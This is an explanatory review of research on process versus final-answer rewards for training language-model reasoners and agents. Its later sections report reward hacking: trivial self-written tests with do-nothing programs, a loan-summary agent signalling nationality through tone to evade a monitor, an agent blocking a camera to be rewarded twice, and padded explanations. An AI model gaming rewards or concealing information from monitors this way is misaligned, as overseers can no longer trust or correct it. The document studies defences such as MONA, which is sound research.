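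### Token credit without a reward model

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive a separate credit for each token from a penalty that many developers already use. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. It is based on the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of a fixed reference model. GRPO normally applies it to each token separately. Yao and colleagues point out that a token also changes what the policy is likely to write next, and therefore the penalties that follow. Their method, FRPO, charges each token for its own log ratio and all later ones:

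$$A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} - \beta \sum_{j=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid y_{<j})}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose it is 0.1 and the log ratios of three tokens are 0.2, 0 and 0.5. The penalties are then 0.07, 0.05 and 0.05. In a successful solution with a GRPO advantage of 0.58, subtracting them gives the tokens 0.51, 0.53 and 0.53. Training already computes these log ratios, so FRPO needs no reward model or extra passes.

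The formula resembles PRIME's, but PRIME rewards tokens that a reward model scores highly, while FRPO penalizes tokens that the policy itself has become more likely to produce. Yao and colleagues call this process-level credit, and they prove that for the ideal policy under such a penalty, each token's log ratio equals the change in a process reward. During training, before the policy is ideal, the log ratio shows where the policy has moved away from the reference model, whether or not the move was an improvement.

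FRPO subtracts the penalty after GRPO has calculated the advantage, so that GRPO doesn't rescale it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies the gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a problem with success rate $p$. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. If developers subtract the penalty from the reward before this division, GRPO rescales the penalty too and gives every token in the solution the same credit. Training collapsed when Yao and colleagues tried this on three sizes of model.

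The next table shows the percentage of problems that the trained models solved in at least one of 16 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Qwen3 base model | No penalty | Penalty on each token alone | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The result for the largest model is impressive, but FRPO did worse than the ordinary penalty at 4 billion parameters, mainly because of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds favours a policy that tries varied approaches. FRPO kept the 30B model's output more varied than the ordinary penalty did, so its lead could be smaller when the model has only one attempt.

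## Do process rewards train better reasoners than final-answer rewards?

In most published comparisons, process rewards train better reasoners than final-answer rewards. On mathematics problems, though, the gain is usually a few percentage points, and some ways of adding step scores produce a worse policy than training on final answers alone. The gains are larger for agents that take dozens of actions before they succeed or fail. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but abandoned them.

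### Early comparisons

Two early experiments favoured process rewards, but neither compared them with a program that simply checks the answer.

Wang and colleagues used their *Math-Shepherd* PRM to train two language models with PPO, giving a reward at the end of each step. They also trained the same models with an ORM, which gave one reward at the end of the solution, and with rejection sampling, where they sampled eight solutions to each question and trained the model to imitate the correct ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on MATH.

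| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with an ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with a PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

The PRM outperformed the ORM by about 2.3 points on GSM8K and by 0.8 and 1.7 points on MATH. Both graders were neural networks built from the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the PRM was the better of two imperfect graders. An answer checker is harder to beat because it makes hardly any mistakes on problems like these.

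The PRM also seems to have become less useful for choosing solutions as the policy improved. Given 256 Mistral attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM chose a correct solution for 37.3% of the problems before reinforcement learning, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning, the majority vote was ahead, at 42.3% to 41.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer strong enough to supervise the improved policy.

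*DeepSeekMath* compared the two kinds of reward under GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Process rewards did better on both benchmarks, but the paper plots the results without giving exact figures. The outcome rewards again came from a trained model, though that model's training labels came from checking answers. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest solutions helped considerably, mostly in the first of two rounds. *DeepSeekMath* also cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, so careful human annotation does not eliminate noisy step scores.

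### Why DeepSeek-R1 used only final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with 671 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. The model received one reward for correct answers, which a program checked by comparing mathematics answers with known ones and running tests on code. It received a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. No trained model graded the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

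DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and gives these reasons for dropping them:

- General reasoning does not divide clearly into small steps.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A trained PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes resources and complicates the whole process.

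*DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for these attempts and warns that they do not prove PRMs cannot produce good reasoning models. It found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding searches, but in large-scale training their benefit was small compared with the extra computation. The same project gives some support to the worry about hacking. DeepSeek used trained reward models to judge whether general answers were helpful, because programs cannot check this. It restricted these preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to hacking.

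DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's approach. It split solutions into parts, searched over them with a trained value model, and then trained the policy and the value model on the results. A text has far more possible continuations than a Go position, so DeepSeek capped the number explored at each point, which could leave the search stuck on poor solutions. The value model was also too hard to train well, so the system did not keep improving over repeated rounds as AlphaGo had.

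Answer checking worked because successes were common enough to learn from. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions to each question, and 93% of these groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 15.6%. The policy also learned from about 5.3 million solutions (512 per update over 10,400 updates), which helped average out the noise in assigning credit.

The base model has to be good enough to produce those successes. DeepSeek's first attempts used models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Small models can still improve, however. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

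Rewarding only the answer also left the policy free to change how it reasoned. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero gradually began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had labelled these habits as good. A PRM that treats everything after the first error as wrong might have discouraged them. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance.

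The method also needs problems whose answers a program can check, or a language model can check against a reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* says that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

### Saving the correct part of a failed solution

A solution that ends in a wrong answer can still contain correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed solutions from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps.

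They also tested whether these openings were useful. The model attempted each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times, and they sampled 32 continuations from the correct opening of every failed attempt. For 8 problems that the model had failed every time, at least one continuation succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because sampling 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings gives the model up to 1,024 more tries per problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts would probably fail the first 32 and then succeed at least once in the next 1,024, even if the openings didn't help.

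Liu and colleagues' training method, VPPO, uses a PRM only to find the first error in a solution. Researchers can check this judgement against human labels, but there is no obvious correct value against which to check a raw step score such as 0.6. Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and treated the first step that scored below 0.8 as the error. Every token in a correct solution gets a credit of 1. In a failed solution, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method then averages the credit over each solution and subtracts the group's mean from every token's credit.

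Suppose the policy attempts a problem four times, and each failed solution goes wrong halfway through. The credits depend on how many attempts succeed:

| Successes out of 4 | Correct solution | Correct opening of a failed solution | Rest of the failed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
| 1 | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| 0 | – | +0.25 | −0.25 |

When every attempt fails, GRPO with only outcome rewards provides no learning signal, but VPPO still reinforces the correct openings. When most attempts succeed, VPPO penalises a correct opening before an error, though less than the error itself. Liu and colleagues therefore set negative credits for correct openings to zero when training an instruction-tuned model.

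The experiments compared VPPO with two other ways of using step judgements, both of which give every token in a solution the same credit. One adds the solution's average PRM score to the outcome reward. The other gives a failed solution more reward if a larger share of its steps comes before the first error. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

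| Starting model | Outcome only (GRPO) | Average step score added | Share of correct steps rewarded | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

Adding average step scores to outcome rewards made all three models worse. Rewarding the share of correct steps did worse than VPPO every time. Both methods rely on locating the first error, but the share-based reward spreads credit over the whole solution, which suggests that it matters which steps get the credit. However, VPPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which could explain some of the difference.

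VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO, and the PRM made each update take only about 1.1 times as long. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole correct opening of a solution, the policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps, so they stopped rewarding the last part of the opening.

VPPO may also widen the range of problems a model can solve. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made right answers more frequent but did not increase the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with VPPO solved 59.9% of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.3% for GRPO, a difference of about four problems.

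### Steps that a program can check

In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) get step rewards without a PRM. A language model reads a reference solution and turns it into a series of questions with checkable answers, ending with the original problem. The policy answers all of them in one response, and a program checks each answer.

The shirt problem might be split into three questions: the reduced price, the tax, and the total. A policy that charges tax on the old price answers 15, 2 and 17, so only its first answer is correct. The method compares answers to the same question across the group. If the other three attempts are entirely correct, all four give the same reduced price, so that answer is neither rewarded nor penalized. The tokens that give the tax and the total each get a penalty of about −1.7. With only an outcome reward, the tokens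 that give the correct reduced price would get the same penalty.

The policy gets no reward for an answer if it got an earlier question wrong, so it cannot collect rewards by skipping the hard parts. Half the attempts in each group use the original problem without the extra questions, because the policy will be given problems in that form later.

Across seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 4.1 points higher than with GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter model. Some of this gain may come from the questions, which show the policy a route to the solution. The method needs a reference solution for each problem, so it cannot help with problems that nobody has solved.

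*GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports similar gains from adding process supervision to GRPO. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 43.6% in one set of experiments and from 51.2% to 52.3% in another, and solutions were 11% and 14% shorter, respectively. S-GRPO, another process-based method, scored below plain GRPO in both sets.

### Proofs

Final-answer rewards are of little use for training a model to write proofs, because the problem usually states the conclusion, leaving no separate answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained with final-answer rewards still often wrote invalid proofs, and often accepted invalid proofs when asked to check them.

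Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a language model as a verifier. It reads a proof, lists any faults and gives a grade of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Its training reward depended on how close its grade came to a mathematician's, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while listing faults that did not exist. They trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade. When the meta-verifier's score was added to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

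The policy writes a proof and then grades it. Its reward, apart from a check on format, is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own grade, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. Suppose the proof is fundamentally flawed, so $s = 0$. If the policy claims it is perfect, the reward is 0. If it gives the proof a 0 and explains the faults well, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so the policy does best if it finds the faults and repairs them before finishing.

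Better policies write proofs whose errors are harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human graders.

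The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the model's own verifier. But the model used a lot of computation. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

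DeepSeek found a use for a trained judge of reasoning less than a year after rejecting PRMs. But the verifier gives one grade to the whole proof, which avoids having to define a step, and GRPO spreads the resulting credit evenly over the proof's tokens. The success of *DeepSeekMath-V2* is good evidence that training can reward sound reasoning, but it doesn't show whether separate rewards for each step would have worked better.

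### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or running code. According to Zhang's survey, a typical attempt at a task takes 10 to more than 100 turns, and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. When a failed attempt is scored only on its outcome, a wrong command on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible ones after it. Research has shifted toward agents in response. Of the 56 main credit assignment methods that Zhang found from January 2024 to July 2026, 31 were for agents or for both agents and reasoning, and 21 for reasoning alone.

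Credit is also harder to measure for agents. To sample continuations from the middle of a written solution, a developer needs only the text so far. To do the same for an agent, the developer must also restore the files, websites or programs it was using to their state at that step, which may be impossible.

Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden fault affects half of all attempts, the agent happens to restart a program exactly when the fault is present, and every attempt succeeds. Restarting might have been essential when the fault was present and harmless otherwise. Or the fault might not have mattered, and restarting when it was absent would have ruined the attempt. The logs would be identical in both cases, so a scorer that reads only the log has to rely on prior knowledge of such tasks.

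In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assessed individual actions without training a PRM or collecting step labels. They gave a commercial model a log of each attempt, including whether it had succeeded, and asked whether each action had made progress towards completing the task. The model answered each yes-or-no question with a probability.

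The method turns each step's score, a probability, into a reward by subtracting the mean for all steps in the group of attempts and dividing by the standard deviation. It then adds this reward to GRPO's advantage. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, and the step scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20. GRPO alone learns nothing about the task. With the step rewards, picking up a required object might score 0.60 and earn a reward of +2.0, while repeating an earlier action might score 0.02 and earn −0.9. Groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training. In the first round, they occurred for 9 of 16 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and for 14 of 16 in WebShop, a simulated online store.

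Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using three algorithms, each with and without the step scores. GiGPO and GraphGPO already assign some credit to individual steps by comparing the outcomes of attempts that pass through the same situation. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Algorithm | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
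| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with step scores | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with step scores | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with step scores | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

The gains over GRPO are far larger than in mathematics. But GiGPO gets most of the ALFWorld improvement without an outside judge, and step scores add only 2 to 7 points to GiGPO or GraphGPO. The large gain therefore comes mainly from assigning credit to individual steps, and less from the source of the scores.

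Scoring the steps took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per run. In ALFWorld, whole runs finished sooner than with plain GRPO because the agents completed their tasks in fewer steps. GRPO with step scores passed an 80% success rate in 70 rounds. GiGPO took 120, and plain GRPO had not passed it after 150.

The step scores needed adjusting for WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored badly and searching scored well. Comparing all steps together would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training and compared each action only with others of its kind, such as one purchase with another. They also note that their reward is not potential-based shaping, so it can change the policy that training produces.

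### How far the gains carry over

Step information seems most useful when the policy usually fails but gets part of the way to a solution. Some of the gains shrink as models improve. Jiang and colleagues' gain was half as large for their larger model as for their smaller one, and the gain in *GRPO-VPS* was smaller where plain GRPO already scored higher. VPPO's gain did not shrink, but its largest policy had only 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

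The successful methods also include the verified outcome in the reward. By contrast, in *Stop Summation* (2025), a policy trained to maximise the sum of its PRM scores learned to write more thinking steps instead of solving the problem.

Small models can learn to reason better by imitating a stronger model, a simpler method that these comparisons usually leave out. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and it reached 55.5% on AIME 2024 without any reinforcement learning. PRIME's best result with a model of that size was 26.7%. DeepSeek also compared the two methods on a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 72.6% with imitation and 47.0% with outcome-only reinforcement learning. A laboratory training its strongest model has no better one to imitate, so process rewards could matter more for that model than for the small models researchers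 usually test.

Part of the improvement may come from imitating another model rather than from more precise credit assignment. Liu and colleagues' PRM and Fan and colleagues' decision model both supply knowledge that the outcome-only policy never receives, and Fan and colleagues do not know what data their decision model was trained on.

Comparisons that ignore differences in computation can also overstate the benefit of process rewards. PRIME and the process advantage verifiers looked better when measured by number of updates than by total computation, whereas VPPO and the agent method added little computation.

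Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that a reward's effect is hard to separate from those of the training algorithm, the data and the way the model samples its answers. They conclude that reported gains are often difficult to interpret and even harder to reproduce. For example, Gao and colleagues found much smaller gains when they reran PRIME.

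## How can process rewards reduce reward hacking?

Process rewards can reduce reward hacking in two ways. They can withhold reward from bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but only if the step scores reflect errors that a check of the final answer would miss. They can also remove the incentive for a plan that cheats over several steps, but only if training rewards each step using its own score and ignores later rewards. Most training on process rewards does not do this.

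### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer checker gives full marks to a model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Cancelling a shared digit also gives the right answer for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, but for no other two-digit fraction below 1, apart from trivial cases such as 10/20.

Suppose a policy tries to simplify 16/64 four times. Two attempts cancel the sixes, which is invalid but happens to give the correct answer, 1/4. The other two divide both numbers by 16. With only an outcome reward, all four receive 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and training doesn't discourage the invalid cancellation. If the other two attempts had failed, training would have reinforced it. If the reward also requires valid steps, the original four attempts receive 0, 0, 1 and 1, and GRPO gives an advantage of −1 to each invalid solution and +1 to each valid one.

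Uesato and colleagues measured how often a 70-billion-parameter model reached right answers through wrong steps on GSM8K. For each training method, human annotators checked 200 solutions with right answers for wrong steps. One solution correctly worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2, which gave the right total for two days.

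Some versions of the model started with only five worked examples in the prompt, and others first learned to imitate human-written solutions. Reinforcement learning then sampled many solutions and trained the model to imitate the ones it kept. In the PRM version, it sampled 96 candidates for each next step and kept the one with the highest score. At test time, either a majority vote or a reward model chose among 96 solutions. Both error columns are percentages, and the last column counts only solutions with right answers.

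| Starting point | Reinforcement learning keeps | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | right answers | vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | (none) | vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Five examples | right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | (none) | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Five examples | highest ORM score | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions | right answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 |
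| Human solutions | highest ORM score | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions | highest PRM score per step | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows have similar rates of wrong answers, but the model trained only on final answers reasoned badly far more often. Training with an ORM instead of final answers cut the reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%. The ORM agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning requires either feedback on the steps or a reward model that has learned to imitate it.

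This is better evidence for imitating human solutions than for process rewards. In the last three rows, the model started from human solutions, and the three kinds of reward led to almost the same reasoning error. The measurements are also noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both annotators had to agree on an error, and 22.8% if one was enough. Grade-school mathematics is also an easy case, because a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to differ more on tasks where bad behavior improves the measured outcome, such as manipulating users into reporting that they are satisfied.

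Newer models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning on harder questions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with outcome rewards. The share of AIME 2024 problems it answered correctly at least once kept rising with more attempts. When a solution also needed sound reasoning to count, the share was much lower and leveled off as the number of attempts approached 64.

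Penalizing every flawed solution from the start of training may not be best. *FAPO* (2025) found solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning throughout training. These solutions sped up the model's progress early on, when it could not yet write fully correct ones, but may have held it back later by reinforcing unreliable habits.

A PRM can also select the training data instead of supplying the reward. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that training directly on PRM scores, or simply adding them to outcome rewards, is unstable. Their method keeps for training right answers whose steps the PRM rates highly and wrong answers whose steps it rates poorly. With a good PRM, this method would drop the solutions that cancel the sixes rather than give them a negative reward. The method improved both final answers and reasoning.

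All these studies evaluate the reasoning a model writes, and rewarding that reasoning for how it looks may make it a less reliable record of what the model does.

### Plans spread over several steps

Some hacks need several steps that each look harmless. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded for passing its own tests. It can write correct but trivial tests and then a program that does almost nothing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove the incentive for such plans even if nobody can detect them.

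MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Myopic optimization means that training credits each action only with the reward for that action. Non-myopic approval is an extra reward from an overseer, which can be a person or a model, for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. Without discounting, the credit for action $i$ is

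$$\text{ordinary training: } \sum_{j=i}^{T} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + r_i^{A},$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is the approval.

In the test-writing task, a language model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. This reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. With invented but plausible scores, the tests receive these credits:

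| Tests | Judge's reward | Reward for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training favors the trivial tests, even though the judge scores this step separately. If the judge gave the trivial tests 0, their total reward would still be 1.00, which is higher than the total for the thorough tests. Under MONA, the two kinds of test get equal credit, and any judge that scores the trivial tests lower makes the model less likely to write them.

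An ordinary PRM has the same weakness if training credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Suppose line 2 of a proof defines a term. A precise definition scores 0.8 but exposes a flaw in line 5, which then scores 0.3. A vague definition scores only 0.6 but hides the flaw, so line 5 scores 0.9. If the other scores are equal, training favors the vague definition, because lines 2 and 5 total 1.5 with it and 1.1 with the precise one. Crediting line 2 with only its own score would favor the precise definition.

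Exact potential-based shaping does not help either, because it preserves the payoff of any plan that the outcome reward pays for.

Training can avoid the problem by treating each step as a separate episode, as Uesato and colleagues did with their PRM. They had also made a similar argument about tampering. An assistant trained on a user's total satisfaction could gain reward by making the user's preferences easier to satisfy. If it is instead trained on ratings of individual actions, an action that changes those preferences gets no credit for the better ratings that follow.

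### How MONA performed

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments they designed to produce hacks over several steps. In the first two, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

The first environment, the test-writing task, used Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model already programmed well, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent had learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. When asked to write a function that sorts a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its function returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

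In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application and then decided, from the summary alone, whether to accept it. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

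The ordinary agent scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant, who should be accepted according to the data, and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left everything else unchanged, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance.

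The monitor does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still used tone. They suggest that the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with MONA, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

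These results are good evidence for the incentive argument, but the environments are artificial and the first two have only two steps. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the test-writing task, the agent could still write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected output. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

MONA's main drawback is lower performance. A MONA agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer sees the value of each action in advance. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it little approval. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people may not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers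 could usually detect and fix.

A developer can compromise by training each action on rewards from the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, this helped the agent complete the task when approval was noisy, but agents trained on rewards from far enough ahead learned to block the camera.

Good approval may be hard to produce. The 99.9% result used approval calculated from a policy that already performed the task correctly. Heath replaced this with a trained model's approval and saw no cheating, but the best run behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with around a million in the originals, so the agents may have learned too little to either cheat or behave as intended.

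### Step scores learned from final answers

Approval also has to be independent of actual results. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The hacking returned, with the agent learning to slant its summaries so that the fixed model would use nationality.

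Sampled continuations produce step labels this way, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude such labels from MONA. The labels can reward a hack in programming, just as they can reward the cancelled sixes. If an agent writes a line that detects the tests and returns the expected outputs, every continuation passes and the line gets a perfect score.

Other scores from earlier sections have the same limitation. Implicit PRMs learn token rewards from outcomes, and the weakest-link method also learns error probabilities from outcomes. Progress measured with a separate prover depends on whether the prover reaches the accepted answer. Fan and colleagues' decision model is partly affected because it received the outcome of each attempt before judging the actions.

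A trained PRM can still be more accurate than its labels, because it can learn to mark down tricks that usually fail, such as cancelling digits. This may be why the ORM of Uesato and colleagues agreed so well with human step labels. But outcome labels don't train a PRM to mark down an error that succeeds every time, such as exploiting a permanent flaw in a test suite.

Human labels and judges that do not see the outcome avoid this problem, though they make other mistakes. Programs can also provide some independent checks. *VeriLogic* (2026), a method for logic problems, rewards the model's submitted proof separately, so a correct final answer alone does not earn the full reward. It does not verify each sentence of the reasoning.

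### An exact process reward

In most experiments, nobody knows the true quality of the reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a higher process reward reflects an improvement or a hack. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can calculate the right reasons.

The task is to explain access decisions. A short list of rules determines whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features of the request, such as the user's role, the target website and any earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. For each decision, the program finds every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which none can be removed without losing that guarantee.

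The policy sees the rules, the request and the decision, and writes two to four sentences of explanation. Another program lists the features that the explanation cites. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision, the reward is

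$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose three features are enough to block a request and form the only minimal reason. An explanation that cites only those three features gets a score of 1. If it also cites five irrelevant features, $P$ falls to 3/8, $R$ stays at 1, and the score drops to 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps with this reward and with several flawed versions. The model's average score, or faithfulness, was 0.731 before this training. The table gives its true faithfulness afterwards on 96 requests under rules it had not trained on. Entries with two numbers show results from two random seeds.

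| What the training reward checks | Steps with no learning signal | True faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reasons | 11 and 24 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The decision only | 137 | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 68 and 51 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 75 | 0.692 |
| Exact reasons, with a language model listing the citations | 26 | 0.865 |

The exact process reward raised faithfulness to a mean of 0.871. The outcome-only reward soon gave every explanation in a group full marks, which left no differences in reward to learn from. This baseline was unusually weak because the prompt already stated the decision. On a hard mathematics problem, the model has to find the answer and can learn much more from outcome rewards.

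A good explanation should be enough to determine the decision, and the reward in the third row measures this. But it doesn't penalize irrelevant features, so citing more of them can never lower the reward. The model learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 with the first seed and from 5.1 to 8.6 with the second. On the held-out requests, the first model's flawed reward was 0.940, while its true faithfulness had fallen to 0.667. The recall-only reward also lacked a penalty for irrelevant features and led to the same behavior.

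The explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. Checking the rewards before training gave a better warning. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote sample explanations of known quality and compared their rewards in pairs. The flawed reward in the third row scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time, and the outcome-only reward did no better than chance.

The result supports process rewards only when they measure the right thing. The experiment used only small models and one family of tasks, and the reward judged the features cited in a short explanation instead of each step of a long argument. The model explained a decision that a program had made, so the experiment did not test whether a model's explanation reflects its own reasons.

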